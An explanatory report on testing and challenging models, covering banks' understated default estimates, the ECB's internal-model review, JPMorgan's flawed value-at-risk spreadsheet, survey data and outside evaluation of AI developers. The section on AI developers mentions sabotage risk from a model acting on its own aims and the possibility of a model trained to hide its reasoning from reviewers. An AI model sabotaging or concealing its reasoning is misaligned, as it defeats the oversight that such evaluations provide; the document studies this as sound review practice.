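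*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares default estimates made while banks were moving their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time. A company might have loans from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital, so only that bank could gain from a lower estimate. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If the other bank put the risk at 1%, the bank that could gain would typically put it between 0.71% and 0.78%.

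Incompetence doesn't explain this well, because the same group of banks showed no such bias in estimates for loans that had not yet moved. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had moved, which suggests they knew those borrowers were riskier. The underestimates were largest where banks gained most from them, such as at banks short of capital and on loans to low-risk companies, where a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital. By Behn and colleagues' rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

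The bias was worse in loans made after the reform. Estimates for existing borrowers' loans didn't change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules, so the banks don't seem to have simply marked down their old estimates. A bank's staff may notice something worrying about a new borrower, such as weak management, and have less reason to record it when doing so means the bank must hold more capital. The researchers accept that other explanations are possible, and their data end in 2012.

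A validator could easily miss a bias of this size. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans with a true default probability of 1%, but its model estimates 0.75%. The model predicts 7.5 defaults, and the bank will see about 10. Even if the model were right, the bank would see 10 or more defaults in about 22% of years, so one year's result is weak evidence of bias. Interest rates can provide another clue. If two groups of borrowers have the same estimated risk and similar collateral, but loan officers charge one group a full percentage point more, the validator should ask what information the officers are using that the model omits.

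### Competence: the European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Between 2016 and 2021 it re-examined models that these banks already had permission to use for calculating their capital. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, which produced more than 5,800 findings. The ECB rated about 30% of them as severe.

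| What the ECB examined | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
|---|---|
| Probability of default, loans to households and small businesses | 67% |
| Share of a loan lost after default, same loans | 95% |
| Both estimates, loans to larger companies and banks | 96% |
| Method for estimating trading losses | About 60% |
| Validation and governance of models of trading partners' defaults | 60% |

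Some of these faults were basic. Many of the models for households and small businesses ranked borrowers poorly. For larger companies, defaults are so rare that some banks couldn't find representative data and didn't base their loss estimates on losses they had recorded.

The banks' own validators should have caught much of this. In a separate review of how 55 banks managed their credit models, 14 of the 45 formal findings concerned validation, more than any other topic. The ECB found that banks often lacked suitable thresholds or analyses for back-testing, ranking, stability and overrides. Without a threshold, a validator can report that defaults were 30% higher than predicted but has no agreed basis for saying that the model failed. Some banks' validators weren't properly independent, and few banks had a comprehensive framework for managing model risk.

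The number of findings probably makes the models look worse than they were. In some cases, national supervisors had previously interpreted the rules differently or given no clear guidance, so a bank could get a finding for doing what its national supervisor had accepted. The ECB also concluded that banks could keep using their models, though 74% of the 253 decisions it issued or was preparing contained at least one limit on a model's use or a change to its results.

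The ECB estimated that these limits, together with model changes it approved during the review, would add 12% to the risk-weighted assets the models covered, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, adjusted for risk, and they determine how much capital it needs. On average, the banks' main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points. The increase fits Behn and colleagues' finding that banks had underestimated risk. But a supervisor can raise a requirement by adding a safety margin to a bad estimate, so it doesn't show that the models now predict better.

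The review shows that challenge can change models when the reviewer has power. The ECB could set binding deadlines and withdraw a bank's permission to use a model, whereas a validator inside a bank has to rely on managers to act.

### Influence: JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was exceeding its limit on value at risk. Value at risk is the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, in this case 5%. According to a 2013 report by a US Senate subcommittee, the office then switched to a new model, which cut its value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach without the traders having to reduce their positions, which later lost at least $6.2 billion.

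The bank's own task force reported that the person who built the new model had never developed a value-at-risk model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data between them by hand. On 23 January, the trader he reported to emailed him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to the extract in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The reviewers approved the model a week later, and the task force found some evidence that the pressure had made them hurry.

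The reviewers noticed that the manual process was prone to error but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. Nobody checked whether it did. The reviewers also asked for only limited back-testing. They didn't compare the new model's results with the old one's because they assumed the new model would be more accurate, being more sophisticated. The comparison would have shown them that the new model suddenly halved the risk estimate, which should have prompted them to investigate.

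The bank later found a mistake in the spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had moved, the model was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum. The task force thought this had probably halved the model's measure of volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

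A proper back-test would probably have exposed an error that large. If the error halved the whole estimate, and daily gains and losses followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed the limit on about 21% of days instead of 5%. Over 60 trading days, the bank would expect about 12 breaches instead of 3.

The reviewers therefore had enough skill to see some of the problems but not enough standing, or perhaps not enough determination, to delay a model that the traders badly wanted. The bank's board seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, the board recommended that directors make clear what they expected of risk staff's "capabilities, stature, and independence", get more systematic reports on model approvals, and be required to approve the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer. These measures would make it harder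 to overrule risk staff quietly if they brought the staff's complaints to the board.

The task force was JPMorgan Chase's own, and the bank acknowledged that regulators might see the facts differently. The Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC as well as the bank, because the OCC had received reports of the breaches and the new model but hadn't questioned them at the time. A correct figure might not have prevented the losses, since managers could have raised the limit, but they would have had to do so knowingly.

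### How many organisations test their models?

Most organisations never have a task force examine their approvals, so most evidence about ordinary practice comes from surveys. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test models if they built their own or had healthier finances. A later federal summary of 2024 data gave higher figures, roughly 80% for accuracy and 75% for bias.

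The hospitals' answers are self-reported, and "checked" can cover very different amounts of testing. A hospital that once calculated an AUC for 200 patients could answer yes, and so could Mass General Brigham, which ran its sepsis model silently for more than five months.

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, published their fourth survey of AI use, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The headline adoption rate was 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reported that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most material.

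Firms know much less about those systems than effective challenge requires. Only 24% said they understood them in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). About 100 firms completed the whole survey. The true share that understand the systems in depth may be lower than 24%, because firms reported on themselves and have little reason to tell their regulator that they don't understand an important system.

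The same survey found that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. For now, this low autonomy limits the harm an unexamined agent can do. It also means that most firms rely on their staff to catch an agent's mistakes.

The FCA reviewed AI in retail finance earlier in the year, after members of parliament criticised regulators, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). In October it took a different approach from the survey by publishing examples of good practice and of areas for improvement in *AI in financial services* (2026). It drew these from its supervision, its contacts with firms, and schemes in which firms try out AI with its help. A validator can use such examples to argue for a test that managers think is unnecessary. The examples can't show how common good practice is, partly because firms that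 volunteer for a regulator's testing scheme are probably more careful than most.

### What can a validator test without the vendor's help?

Vendors often keep a model's code, training data and even its list of inputs secret because competitors could copy them. If a lender buys a credit score instead of building its own, a validator who can submit applications and see the scores can still learn a good deal about the model.

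| Question | Test the lender can run alone | What it needs the vendor for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score work on our customers? | Score past applicants and compare with what they did | Whether the vendor trained on those same people |
| What does it predict? | See whether it tracks late payment, default or bankruptcy most closely | The exact definition of the target |
| How does an input affect it? | Submit the same application twice with one detail changed | Why the model has that pattern |
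| Does it make more mistakes for some groups? | Compare error rates by group | Which records the developers left out |
| Has the vendor changed it? | Rescore the same 200 applications every month | What changed, and whether it will change again |

A hospital could have found the health-cost model's main fault without seeing the model's code, by comparing the scores with its patients' records, both of which it already had. That comparison would have been a better use of a validator's time than asking the vendor for the formula.

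Testing a model without access to its code or training data is weakest on rare combinations of inputs. A model with 50 yes-or-no inputs can receive more than a quadrillion different applications, so the validator can try only a tiny fraction and has to guess where the model is likely to fail. With access, the validator could see, for example, that the vendor had almost no records of farmers. Because the vendor may have trained the model on the lender's old loans, the lender should test it on loans made after the vendor finished building it, and ask the vendor for that date in writing.

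A buyer has the most leverage before it signs. It can ask for a definition of the target, a summary of the training data, notice before any change, and permission to run its own tests and keep the results. A large bank may get all of these, but a small one may not, particularly where a few suppliers dominate. In the UK survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. If the vendor refuses, the lender can still limit what it uses the score for, or compare the score with its own simple model and send applicants on whom the two disagree to a loan officer.

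### Outside review of AI developers

This problem is more serious for the companies that build the most capable AI models, because often only they can examine a new model closely. Some now write down their argument that a model is safe enough to use and invite outsiders to criticise it.

In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that one of its models, acting on its own aims, would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument and evidence. It has also reviewed later reports of this kind. These reviews resemble a review of conceptual soundness more than a performance test, because the reviewer asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and which assumptions the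 argument depends on.

The value of such a review depends on what the reviewer can check. A reviewer with access to a model can rerun a test that the company says the model fails less than 1% of the time. Without the training records, though, the reviewer has to take the company's word that it never trained the model to hide its reasoning. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model's development. METR depended on OpenAI for the accuracy of those answers, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published account.

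METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' goodwill for future access. It also can't stop a release. Unlike a bank validator's objections, which usually stay inside the bank, METR's disagreements are public, so a company that ignores them risks its reputation.

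### AI agents as validators

Validators are expensive and short of time, so some banks and researchers want AI agents to do part of the work. One such agent, described earlier, judged a credit model sound because its most important inputs looked relevant. To find out whether agents help, a bank needs a fair comparison. If it replaces a slow manual process with organised files, automatic tests and an agent, the new process will probably find more faults, but the improvement may come entirely from the files and tests.

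*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, November 2026) proposes a way to separate what an AI agent adds to validation from what ordinary automation adds. The bank first builds a workflow without an agent, in which software runs a fixed set of tests and people make the decisions. It then adds an agent for one task and credits it only with finding faults that the fixed tests missed. If an ordinary test could catch what the agent found, the bank adds that test to the workflow before the next round, so the agent gets credit for the discovery only once. The agent can never waive a test or approve a model.

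The paper tries out the scoring on six versions of an invented credit scorecard, which together contained five faults. The fixed tests already reported three of them. One of the other two was in a version whose developer claimed its predictions were well calibrated, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults against 20 expected. Five simple programs, each following a script, stood in for agents.

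| Scripted behaviour | Faults found (of 5) | Found beyond the fixed tests (of 2) | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reviewer | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats what the tests reported | 3 | 0 | None |
| Asks for more evidence about everything | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary requests |
| Reports every difference as a fault | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms about 14 harmless details |
| Believes the developer | 3 | 0 | Endorsed all 3 false claims |

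The four bad reviewers each score three out of five on the ordinary count of faults found, which might look respectable, but none of them found anything new. When the researcher added a test for calibration within each group, the program that only repeats test results rose to four out of five, even though it hadn't changed. A bank that tracked only that score would think its agent had improved.

These results show that the scoring can distinguish between behaviours the researcher wrote in advance. They are not evidence about real agents, and Ahmadi Achachlouei states that "No LLM agent has been evaluated yet". Software used to judge a validator also has to be checked, since earlier versions of this test passed all of their own checks despite containing nine flaws. One flaw meant that the software never ran the model it was meant to compare, so every comparison passed.

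An agent that finds nothing new could still save time, for example by explaining a fault or drafting the report. The protocol counts this separately, in hours, after subtracting the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work. The average saving per validation has to exceed

(*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*

where *C* is the fixed cost of the agent, *N* the number of validations, *c* the extra cost of each one and *r* the cost of an hour of staff time. With a fixed cost of $100,000, 20 validations, $100 for each and staff at $150 an hour, the agent has to save more than 34 hours each time. With 50 validations it has to save more than 14, so an agent that pays for itself at a large bank may not at a small one.

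The paper also sets out a first trial with a real agent, using 12 private families of cases with two versions each. Two validators would score the output without knowing whether an agent had produced it. A missing or unusable answer would count as missing every fault. The trial would fail if fewer than 20 of the 24 answers were complete, if the validators' agreement (kappa) were below 0.6, or if checking an answer typically took more than half an hour. Even if the agent made no serious mistake in any of the 12 families, its true failure rate could be as high as about 22%, so a bank would need far more evidence before relying on the agent.
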